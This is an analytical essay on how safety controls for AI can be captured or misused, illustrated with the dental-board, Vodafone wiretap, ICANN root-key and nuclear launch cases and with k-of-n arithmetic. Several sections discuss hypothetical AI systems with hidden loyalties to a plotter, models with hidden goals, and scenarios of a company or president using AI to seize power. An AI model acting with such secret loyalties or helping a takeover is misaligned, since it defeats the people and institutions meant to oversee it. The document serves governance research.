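Telephone exchanges contain software that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls when the law allows it. Vodafone Greece's exchanges, made by Ericsson, had the call-copying software, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that operators use to set up wiretaps and keep a record of them. In the summer of 2004, intruders secretly added their own software and switched the copying on. The exchanges then sent the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister and several ministers, to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Vodafone's staff did not notice the wiretaps because they did not have the program that would have listed them.

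The intruders accidentally exposed themselves in January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden code in March. Vodafone removed it at once and told the government two days later. The removal alerted the intruders, and investigators lost their best chance of tracing the phones. The public learned of the affair in February 2006. Greek investigators later suspected US intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

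In this case, intruders stole control of Vodafone's wiretapping system. Vodafone gained nothing, and a regulator fined it 76 million euros. Penalties for misusing a wiretap would have done little to deter the intruders, because nobody could identify them. Better security and an independent record of every wiretap would have helped more. The record would also have exposed any employee who abused the system from inside.

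### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Occupational licensing works much like a compute gate, because it controls who may enter a field. It is meant to protect customers from incompetent or dishonest practitioners. The people who know an occupation best usually earn their living from it, and in many US states they run the boards that license it.

Six of the eight members of the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist elected by hygienists and a member of the public appointed by the governor.

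Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and many of the board's members earned substantial fees from it. By about 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less, some at kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

The board opened an investigation led by one of its dentists, and the hygienist and the public member took no part. From 2006 it sent at least 47 official letters telling whiteners and the makers of their products to stop, and many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also wrote to mall operators urging them to expel the kiosks, and the whiteners stopped offering their services.

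State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. The board could ask a state court to stop anyone it thought was practising dentistry without a licence, and a judge would then have had to settle the question. The board got the same result by sending letters, which did not need a judge's approval.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board in 2010. The board argued that it was protecting public health. The FTC rejected this, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. In 2011 it ordered the board to stop sending such letters but did not fine the board.

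The board then argued that it was a state agency, and that competition law generally does not apply to a state's own decisions. The Supreme Court ruled against it by 6 votes to 3 on 25 February 2015, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that when active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not work in the same market. The court did not decide whether teeth whitening was safe.

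Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, considered it enough that North Carolina had made the board a state agency. He also found the new rule vague because the majority did not explain how many practitioners amount to control. Under the ruling, a medical board that has to wait for an official's approval may be slower to stop a dangerous doctor, and the official may know less medicine than the board.

This is the clearest case of capture described so far. The dentists held a power meant to protect patients, they gained when cheaper competitors left, and customers paid more without getting safer treatment. The complaints about prices and the absence of the two members who were not dentists are better evidence of motive than investigators usually find. A sincere belief that only dentists should treat teeth, which the board could offer as a defence, would not explain why it avoided asking a judge.

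### What licensing does to wages and quality

One board's conduct does not show how licensing usually works. Economists have made much broader comparisons of licensed and unlicensed workers, and they disagree about how much more licensed workers earn.

Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, surveyed US workers and found that 29 per cent needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed ones. Maury Gittleman, Mark Klee and Kleiner (2018) used a larger government survey with more detail about each worker and found a difference less than half as large. Beth Redbird (2017), in *The New Closed Shop?*, followed occupations over three decades as states began to license them and found no significant rise in wages.

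The results differ mainly because licences are not assigned at random. People who obtain one may be more able or ambitious, and would then earn more anyway. States may also license occupations whose pay is already rising. Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to avoid these problems in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) by comparing the same occupation in states that license it more and less often. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15 per cent and reduces employment in the occupation by about 29 per cent.

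Higher pay does not prove misuse, because training costs money and better-trained workers may deserve more. Licensing's effect on quality is a better guide to whether it protects the public, but the evidence on that effect is mixed.

*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the dental records of new US Air Force recruits, who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, but dental care cost more there. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), however, found that deaths of mothers fell by about 7 per cent when US states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century.

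The two findings are compatible because licensing midwives set a minimum standard in a field where some had no training, while stricter rules for dentists raised a standard that was already high. An AI licence could likewise do a great deal of good at first and then, as its holders tightened it, mostly keep out competitors. This would be weak capture in Moss and Carpenter's sense, since the licence could still do more good than harm.

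### Who found the misuse, and how long it took

| Case | What came to light | Who uncovered it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM relay stations | hidden US antennas (never officially confirmed) | a journalist with confidential sources | about 3 years |
| FBI searches | more than 278,000 improper searches | government auditors, who reported to a secret court | about 2 to 3 years for most |
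| Dental board | letters that drove out competitors | the FTC | about 4 years until the FTC's complaint |
| Vodafone Greece (theft) | wiretaps on about 100 people | Ericsson's engineers, after a fault | about 18 months |

In these cases, the people whom the control was meant to protect never found the misuse themselves. Teeth-whitening customers saw only that the kiosks had gone, and Americans could not know that the FBI had searched for their names. Even UNSCOM's trained investigators could not detect what was inside its own relay stations. Its technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals but never identified the source. Gellman reports that an Iranian agent in Baghdad correctly guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building, and that Britain, which had intercepted his message, asked the NSA about it in May 1997. Britain got no explanation, and the public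 learned nothing for almost two more years.

Whether misuse could be proved or counted depended more on good records than on secrecy or the number of victims. The dental board put its threats in writing, so the FTC could prove what it had done, and the FBI's search logs let auditors count mistakes that no victim could have reported. Vodafone had no record of the wiretaps, and UNSCOM had no inventory of equipment it had built and checked itself.

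The abuses took a long time to expose and even longer to remedy. The Supreme Court ruled almost nine years after the dental board's first letters, and by then the teeth-whitening providers had lost years of business. The typical delay before exposure is probably longer than in the known cases, since some abuses are still secret.

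## Could a captured control help someone take or keep political power?

A president or the head of an AI company might misuse a safety control to take over a country, whereas the dentists on North Carolina's licensing board misused their protective power to gain fees. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They say little about the capture of safety controls, but a shutdown right, monitoring or a compute gate could help such a group seize power or help others stop it.

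### The people who can refuse

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one at a time, until courts and legislators can no longer stop them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup from start to finish.

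Anyone who tries to take or keep political power needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to carry out orders, and everyone else has to put up with the result. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed, because few of them want to fight their own side. This is why a small part of an army can be enough. The plotters take the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. In Ghana, one military government met such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

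Advanced AI could make the help of soldiers and officials unnecessary. A leader would no longer have to persuade either group if robots did the soldiers' work and software did the officials' work. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to overthrow a government. He suggests this is because the weapons need soldiers to operate them and armies buy from several companies, and AI could change both.

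### Three dangers and what a control could add

Forethought identifies three risk factors. The last column of this table applies them to safety controls.

| Risk factor | How it could arise | What a captured control could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to a leader | a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they do with an illegal order | a shutdown right could remove rival systems that refuse illegal orders |
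| Hidden loyalties | a company's chief has AI systems build successors that secretly serve the chief | a compute gate could deny outside auditors the AI they need to find the loyalty |
| Exclusive access | a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's | a pause on everyone but its enforcer could create the gap |

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows how a government might come to prefer AI that does not refuse. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists they are legal. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a model trained to refuse some tasks can be a risk to the military that uses it. The court was not considering a coup, and an army needs reliable equipment. But a supplier that wants to keep its contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

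A ruler could use monitoring records of prompts and cloud accounts to identify opponents to target. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them enforce minor laws only against their opponents.

### How much of a lead a pause can create

Whoever has the strongest AI is already dangerous, so a captured control matters only if it adds to that danger. For a pause on AI development, a simple model gives a rough answer. Let L be the holder's lead over its rivals in months of ordinary progress, s the holder's pace, r the rivals' pace, and P the number of months that pass. An ordinary pace is 1, and a pause sets it to 0. Then

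lead afterwards = L + (s − r) × P

With invented figures and a period of 12 months:

| Case | L | s | r | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, no pause | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Close race, only the rivals pause | 3 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Holder starts behind, only the rivals pause | −6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Holder's AI speeds up its own research, no pause | 3 | 5 | 1 | 51 |
| The same, only the rivals pause | 3 | 5 | 0 | 63 |
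| Everyone pauses, including the holder | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In a close race, a selective pause makes the holder's lead five times as long, and it can move a holder who was behind into the lead. When the holder is already pulling away, the same pause lengthens the lead by less than a quarter. A captured pause is therefore most useful to someone who does not yet have the strongest AI.

The length of the pause also matters. If a court lifted a selective pause after 27 days, which is how long the ban on dealings with Anthropic stood, the pause would add less than a month to the holder's lead at the ordinary pace of AI progress. The holder also needs its own AI project or control of someone else's. Without one, a government could stop every developer in the country and still have no lead.

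### From a pause to a seizure of power

Forethought mentions that a leading project could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and that government centralisation could create a lead of many years. It does not analyse a selective pause in detail. The hypothetical sequence below shows what such a pause would require.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. After an AI accident, a legislature lets one official, who answers to the president, pause the training of advanced AI | the law requires no prior review |
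| 2. The official pauses every developer except a government project | the law allows self-exemption, or nobody stops a breach of it |
| 3. Within a year the project has much stronger AI than anyone else in the country | the project has enough chips and skilled people, and the pause lasts |
| 4. Monitoring records show who is organising against the president, and prosecutors charge some of them with minor offences | the records cover ordinary users, and staff agree to search them |
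| 5. The official refuses chips to opposition parties, newspapers and universities that want comparable AI | they cannot get it from abroad or from freely available models |
| 6. The president replaces many officials and soldiers with AI that obeys the president | the AI is good enough, and those who pay for it and install it go along |
| 7. A court orders an end to the pause, and the president ignores it | enough of the armed forces obey, and the rest do nothing |

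If each of the seven steps had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be about 8 per cent. This shows why a plausible story can still be unlikely. It is not a forecast, because the 70 per cent is arbitrary and other sequences could end the same way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about AI catastrophes in general. They write that each link needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not support the whole chain.

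Safety controls accomplish most of what the first five steps require, but none of them gives the president command of an army of robots. That matters because Davidson thinks a president could carry out a coup with loyal AI systems alone, but finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough. He expects a plotter with exclusive access to use it mainly to ask the AI for political and technical advice on getting loyal systems into the government and the army. A captured control would therefore probably help with a coup but not be enough to carry one out.

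Keeping power may require less than taking it. A ruler who already commands the police and the courts could use monitoring to find opponents and a compute gate to deny them good AI, without replacing any soldiers. Davidson sees a very large risk that a leader of an already autocratic country, such as China or Russia, will gain complete control.

### Who could still say no?

The holder's own staff are a weaker check on the misuse of a safety control than soldiers are on a coup, because a pause needs fewer people and most of them would have no reason to think they were helping a coup. Occupying the capital takes at least a few battalions, while a pause takes only an official, some lawyers and the companies that comply. If chips needed licences that expire, the holder could impose a pause just by not signing the renewals.

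The armed forces are a stronger check as long as they consist of people. Davidson says US military personnel are very strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. But this check could fail before the military is fully automated. He thinks 10 per cent of military systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

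A court might have no clear law to apply. Davidson believes that a robot army under the president's sole command would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Even if a court ruled clearly, officials would have to carry out the ruling, and the president may have replaced those officials.

The holder could not control foreign states. An American pause would not stop a Chinese developer, for example, so the holder would have a lead only over domestic rivals. Opponents could try to rent AI abroad or run a foreign model on a small number of chips, which a compute gate would do little to prevent. But if they did get help from abroad, the holder could accuse them of working for a hostile power.

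Plotters may also fear their own AI. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Davidson as a reason for hope, since a company that can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model has hidden goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because a company might trust its private tests and might already have decided the model was safe enough to sell. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than competitors spread theirs, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so.

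A selective pause makes this danger worse for everyone else because it stops the developers who could have used systems of similar strength to check the holder's AI, and leaves the most capable project in the country running without that check.

### How far would AI have to advance?

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than anything that existed then. It meant AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks, which it said could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. In November 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* found no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority and no sign that AI let small groups seriously threaten the nation's survival.

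Both judgments are older than the models of 2026, and the distance now differs a good deal from one ability to another.

Anthropic's Mythos model and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents suggest that AI hacking has come closest to what Forethought described. Taking over many military systems at once would be far harder, and it would be of little use to a plotter until those systems could fight without people.

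AI was already getting better at persuasion in 2025. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. Such results surprised Davidson. He expected strategic planning to come later, because developers cannot score a political plan as easily as a piece of code.

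Searching records for a government's critics does not require superhuman ability. Anthropic kept its ban on mass surveillance with AI's existing abilities in mind.

Public evidence about robots that could replace soldiers is much thinner, and Anthropic did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal decisions. Hidden loyalties also face technical obstacles. Davidson points out that an army would use hundreds of different AI systems, that contractors would review the designs, and that a better test could reveal a hidden loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model.

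On this evidence, someone could use the AI of late 2026 to identify and harass opponents, as in the hypothetical scenario, but probably could not use it to replace an army.

### One estimate and its basis

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson said 10 per cent, and added that the figure was "very made up". He reasoned that a few companies will probably develop extremely capable AI, and that their leaders or the government will probably want more power. He then picked out two less likely steps, a decision to do something outrageous and its technical success, and gave each about 40 per cent:

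0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

He put this at roughly 10 per cent, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. The result depends heavily on the guesses, since 30 per cent for each step would give 9 per cent and 50 per cent would give 25 per cent. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the risk would come from a captured safety control, which could be a small part of it.

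### The switch that companies already hold

An AI developer can also be the holder. Even where the government has no right to shut models down, every developer can withdraw its own. Developers also have the strongest versions of their models before anyone else. Davidson notes that an AI company gets exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially to get it. He also says that very little now constrains the companies.

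*AI Integrity* (2026) warns that company executives may face unprecedented temptation to give AI systems secret loyalties if capabilities suddenly jump. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), companies or countries at the frontier could also use a temporary advantage to shape regulation and make their power last.

A public control might prevent a takeover like the one in a Forethought scenario. In it, a company uses AI to automate its research and then its other work, until it has no employees who could object. It builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to build armed drones and takes over the capital. A compute gate could have slowed the company before it had the factories, and monitoring its computing use could have alerted officials to how fast its AI was improving. An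 order to shut down would have come too late once the drones existed.

Forethought recommends several measures that are themselves safety controls. It wants companies to report their AI's capabilities and use of computing power, and suggests that governments could require approval for especially dangerous projects. It also proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Such a switch could stop robots attacking a parliament, but someone trying to seize power could also use it to stop robots defending one. Forethought's proposals generally involve several parties for this reason.

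Readers of the report warned that a leader who fears a coup by an AI company might respond by putting allies in charge of it, which would make a coup by the leader easier. Another reader replied that only one small group can win a contest for power, and that its members may betray each other, so nearly everyone does better by preventing coups altogether. Forethought similarly argues that leaders who don't know who will end up with the power have good reason to support strong protections. This argument is persuasive early on, but much less so to a leader who already expects to win.

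Controls that prevent illegal seizures of power can also protect a bad government. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and asked whether AI that always upholds the law would make states too stable. Davidson agreed that a simple rule of always upholding the law might lock in too much. In an autocracy, where the ruler writes the law, a shutdown right that works as intended could disable AI used by people trying to restore elections.

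### When a public control lowers the danger

The formula for a lead also applies when a pause binds only the leader. If a company is 12 months ahead and has to stop for 9 months while its rivals continue at their usual pace, its lead falls to 3 months. The same legal power can therefore create or end exclusive access, depending on which companies it stops.

Whether it is more dangerous to have a public control or to lack one depends partly on who would otherwise hold the strongest AI. If one company is pulling far ahead, a public control is one of the few things that could stop it from gaining exclusive access, so lacking one is the greater risk. If several companies are close together, they already limit each other, and a government that can stop all of them while continuing its own project may create the kind of lead it says it wants to prevent.

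The holder's other powers matter just as much. An official who can pause AI training but commands no troops and runs no AI project has little to gain politically from a selective pause, unless the official takes orders from a president. A president who has all three powers could use each to strengthen the others. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than today's lack of constraints on companies, but several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

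Any government that holds a shutdown right should have to stop its own comparable projects when it stops everyone else's. A government that pauses its own work may fall behind a foreign rival that does not, so it may hesitate to order a pause that is needed. An exemption for defensive work would reduce both risks, but it would also give a president who wanted a lead the easiest way to get one.

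## Does dividing control among several parties prevent misuse?

Under k-of-n control, at least k of n keyholders must agree before anyone can use a control. For example, a president who needed signatures from people outside the government could not order a selective pause alone. The requirement makes misuse harder if the keyholders decide independently, but requiring more signatures also raises the chance that one will be missing in a real emergency.

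### Splitting a secret key

Some controls depend on a secret key, such as the one that would sign licences for chips. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of five people should be able to recover it. The person who splits it picks a random number, here 3, and gives keyholder number x this share:

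share = remainder of (7 + 3x) after division by 11

The five shares are 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. They are points on a line that starts at 7, and two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can recover the 7. A keyholder who has only the 10 knows that the secret and the random number add up to 10. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one random number, so that keyholder can't rule out any of them. To require three keyholders, the splitter adds a second random number, which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine. Real keys use far larger numbers.

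The method is weakest when the keyholders combine their shares, because whoever runs the computer that combines them could copy the complete key. To guard against this, engineers can combine the shares inside a sealed device. They can also give each keyholder a separate signing key and build the control to respond only to k valid signatures, so that no complete key ever exists.

### Three signatures out of five

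Suppose a shutdown right has five independent keyholders. Each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a misuse when somebody proposes one, and a 10 per cent chance of being absent or refusing in a real emergency. These figures are invented. The chance that at least k of the five join a misuse is

P(misuse) = sum of C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5 − j), from j = k to j = 5

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of five. In an emergency, the control fails when fewer than k keyholders are present and willing.

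| Signatures needed (k) | Chance of wrongful use | Chance of failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures keeps both errors, misuse and failure to act in a real emergency, below 1 per cent. The best number of signatures depends on how much harm each error does. If attempts at misuse and real emergencies are equally common, two signatures are better than three when a failure to act does more than nine times as much harm as a misuse.

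### Five keyholders with one superior

If all five keyholders obey one superior, who has a 10 per cent chance of misusing the control, the chance of wrongful use is at least 10 per cent however many signatures are required, because the superior's order produces all five. Partial dependence also weakens the protection. When three signatures are required, the chance of wrongful use is 2.8 per cent if two of the five keyholders obey the same superior, and 10 per cent if three do.

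Parties that share an interest can misuse their control together without anyone ordering them to. The dentists on North Carolina's licensing board, for example, acted to drive out cheaper competitors without instructions from a superior. The number of signatures required therefore matters less than who can dismiss, pay or frighten the people who sign. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but not to get their consent. Requiring their consent would add little protection against a president who could dismiss all three.

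### Permission to stop or permission to run

The arrangements so far required signatures to switch a system off. If a system instead runs only while k of n keyholders approve, it stops as soon as n − k + 1 of them refuse. If approval must be unanimous among five keyholders, any one of them can switch the system off alone. With the same 10 per cent figures, the chance of a wrongful stop is 41 per cent.

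If approval from any one of five keyholders is enough to keep a system running, a wrongful stop requires all five to withhold approval. But a dangerous system then has a 41 per cent chance of staying on in an emergency, because at least one keyholder may still approve it.

Whether the parties must agree to keep chips running or to disable them matters most for chips with expiring licences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling someone's chips would require all of those states to withhold licences. This would protect a country from one hostile government, but one friendly government could also keep a dangerous data centre running.

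### The keys to the internet's root zone

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine. The signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key, which a thief could use to make false addresses look genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

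About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a ceremony to sign the next three months' working keys with the root key. The root key stays inside a sealed device that works only after three of seven outside "crypto officers" insert their smart cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires these officers to come from separate organisations. They may not be affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (which maintains the root zone).

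| What someone needs | Who has it | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Smart cards that activate the device | seven outside officers for each site | 3 of 7 |
| Shares of the key that protects the backups | seven other outsiders | 5 of 7 |
| A deposit box with an officer's card in it | the officer has one key, a staff member another | both |
| The safes | two staff members, one for each safe | both |
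| The room with the safes | a staff administrator and a staff witness | both |

According to RIPE NCC (2020), the officers take their deposit-box keys home but leave their cards in the safe. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes from physical separation.

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least 13 people who must attend, including the three officers and an outside auditor. The organisers try to have a fourth officer there in case one cannot take part. ICANN streams each ceremony, publishes the script and the software, and lets participants object during it. In 2024 it reported that the annual audit of the root key had found no exceptions for the fourteenth year in a row (ICANN, 2024).

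### A broken lock and a pandemic

The worst recorded problems were failures to act, not misuse. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, a safe in El Segundo would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes about 20 hours of drilling over two days, made harder by the safe's defences against burglars. The organisers worried that the officers would have to fly home before the locksmith finished. The group held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February, in time for one participant to catch a postponed flight, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

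The next ceremony was due in April, when the pandemic made it almost impossible to bring together officers from several countries. If nobody signed, the existing signatures would expire in July and many computers would reject genuine addresses. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, from a normal meeting down to suspending the signatures.

ICANN chose the third option, a ceremony run by staff. Four of the seven officers sent their secure credentials to four separate ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area and took part by video. Seven people attended in person and signed nine months of material so that nobody would have to meet again that year. Releasing the extra signatures three months at a time limited the risk, but ICANN now held signatures that would normally have required later ceremonies.

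When ICANN was considering using the officers' credentials in their absence in March, Sergey Myasoedov objected on a technical mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system (Myasoedov, 2020). His objection was reasonable because one organisation's staff now had all the cards they needed. But the officers had consented, outsiders could watch, and the alternative could have caused widespread outages.

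The episode also showed that the three-of-seven rule could be bypassed. ICANN had designed its sites so that staff could run a ceremony alone in a disaster, and staff had previously drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. Davies explains that the design mainly guards against undetected access, since ICANN can replace the root key if it discovers an intrusion. But replacement is slow, and Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, describe the latest planned one as a multi-year process. The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2026, and ICANN was still assessing its effects on some systems four days later, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

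The ceremonies also leave some powers undivided. The officers control the root key, which signs only other keys, and do not decide which names appear in the root zone. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the 14 current officers come from 13 countries, but both sites are in the United States, so the US government could close them. In 2020 ICANN discussed with that government how to keep access to the sites if restrictions tightened.

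A more basic problem is that the ceremonies are far too slow to be a model for an AI shutdown right in an emergency. The policy requires ICANN to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. Detecting misuse afterwards also helps less, because the holder of a captured shutdown right can do the harm openly and at once.

### Two launch officers and one president

Nuclear launch procedures divide control while allowing much faster action. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has to agree. Two-person rules apply below the president. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that an order is authentic and then turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally requires a second centre to do the same.

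These rules guard against an intruder, a forged order and a launch officer who acts alone. They offer little protection against a bad order from the president, because officers check who sent it, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they would have only minutes to decide and would know little about the situation.

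Speed is a serious reason for leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to one person. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so a president who had to find two colleagues first might lose the chance to respond. An enemy who knew this might be more willing to attack.

The reason for letting a US president order a nuclear strike alone is much weaker when no attack is under way. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a first strike, the secretary of defence should confirm that the order was authentic and the attorney general should confirm that it was legal. A president can dismiss both officials, but doing so takes time and attracts attention.

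Requiring two technicians to shut down an AI would stop a disgruntled technician from switching off a hospital's AI. But if both technicians take orders from one official, it would not stop that official from suspending a critic's model.

### Who would sign the rules inside a chip?

FlexHEG, the design that seals a supervising processor in with each AI chip, raises the question of who may change that processor's rules. The rules could, for example, block the training of models above a certain size until they pass safety checks. Aarne and Petrie, whose work the British research agency ARIA commissioned, propose this procedure for changing them:

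1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of several approvers in the processor. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. The processor accepts new rules or firmware only if every approver has signed them.
3. Each update expires after a fixed period, for example three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
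5. If an update expires without a replacement or an extension, the chip locks or falls back to stricter basic rules.

Requiring every approver's signature would stop a majority from imposing rules that look neutral but target one state. For example, a majority could slow a type of chip used mainly by that state, or press a leading developer to share its technology. If approval instead takes k of n votes, a state can block such a rule alone only if it has at least n − k + 1 votes, and major states would probably insist on that many.

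Requiring unanimity also has drawbacks for safety. The approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and negotiations may not keep up with the technology. A supermajority could overrule one reckless or dominant state, and some governments might prefer that arrangement if they did not expect to be the one overruled.

Gomes also supports FlexHEG and argues for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could organise inspections, but creating one would not settle whose signatures the chips require.

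### Would rivals deadlock?

Deadlock is a serious risk when permission to run expires unless it is renewed. Suppose each of three approvers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to extend the current rules at each quarterly deadline. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one failed extension in a year is 72 per cent. It falls to 11 per cent if two signatures are enough, and to 0.4 per cent if one is enough. Real refusals would probably cluster during diplomatic crises.

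Each approver could use the threat of a lockdown to demand concessions. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules would have even more to gain, because withholding approval would disable everyone else's chips but not its own.

A majority rule makes deadlock less likely, but if there are only three approvers, any two can make demands of the third. If one approver can extend the rules alone, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Attestation could expose this by showing which rules each chip was using, but the state might claim that some chips were lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that cannot sign two conflicting updates, though they leave the details to future research.

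One proposal for making deadlock less harmful is to let a chip whose rules have expired still run small computations and models that authorities had already approved. Its proponents compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but they expect it to be too difficult for early versions. Another option is to allow future rule changes only if they loosen restrictions. This would prevent anyone from adding abusive restrictions, but it would also prevent them from adding necessary ones or forcing owners to install security fixes.

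If every approving government had a veto, any one of them could stop services that other countries depend on. Some readers may still welcome this arrangement because AI development would continue only while all the approvers agreed, which is a coherent position for someone who fears AI more than its absence.

Rivals might also leave the agreement altogether. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rival powers, neither gains by breaking the agreement first if

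W × (1 − d) × v < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race if keeping the agreement is worth 1, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as v stays below 74 per cent. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how much governments value winning. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe, which may make the agreement look more stable than it would be.

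Aarne and Petrie judge that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules inside the chips. Under the verification agreement, the chips would only produce proof of the computations they had run, and states would respond to violations by other means. No party would gain a new control over the chips that it could misuse, but the chips would have no mechanism to stop a dangerous training run.

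### Could the chip maker keep a hidden route?

Dividing the signing keys among several parties does little to prevent misuse if the manufacturer can bypass them. A hidden command could let the manufacturer disable a chip, or exempt a friend's chips, without any approver's signature.

Open designs would make this harder because rivals could examine the circuits and software themselves. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware, and seL4, an open-source operating system kernel, already provide parts that FlexHEG could use. But such projects usually have little money, and reviewers can miss subtle weaknesses in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest that rival states should design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice to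 each other. This would work better for software than for the tamper-proof enclosure, because engineers cannot prove a physical barrier secure as reliably as they can software.

An honest design also needs an honest factory. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design. If they test a fraction p of the chips and m of them contain a hidden change, the chance of testing at least one altered chip is

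1 − (1 − p)^m

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered chip when 1,000 have been altered, but less than a 10 per cent chance when 100 have. Sampling is therefore better at catching a change that affects a whole country's chips than one aimed at a single company. Inspectors must also be able to recognise the change when they see it.

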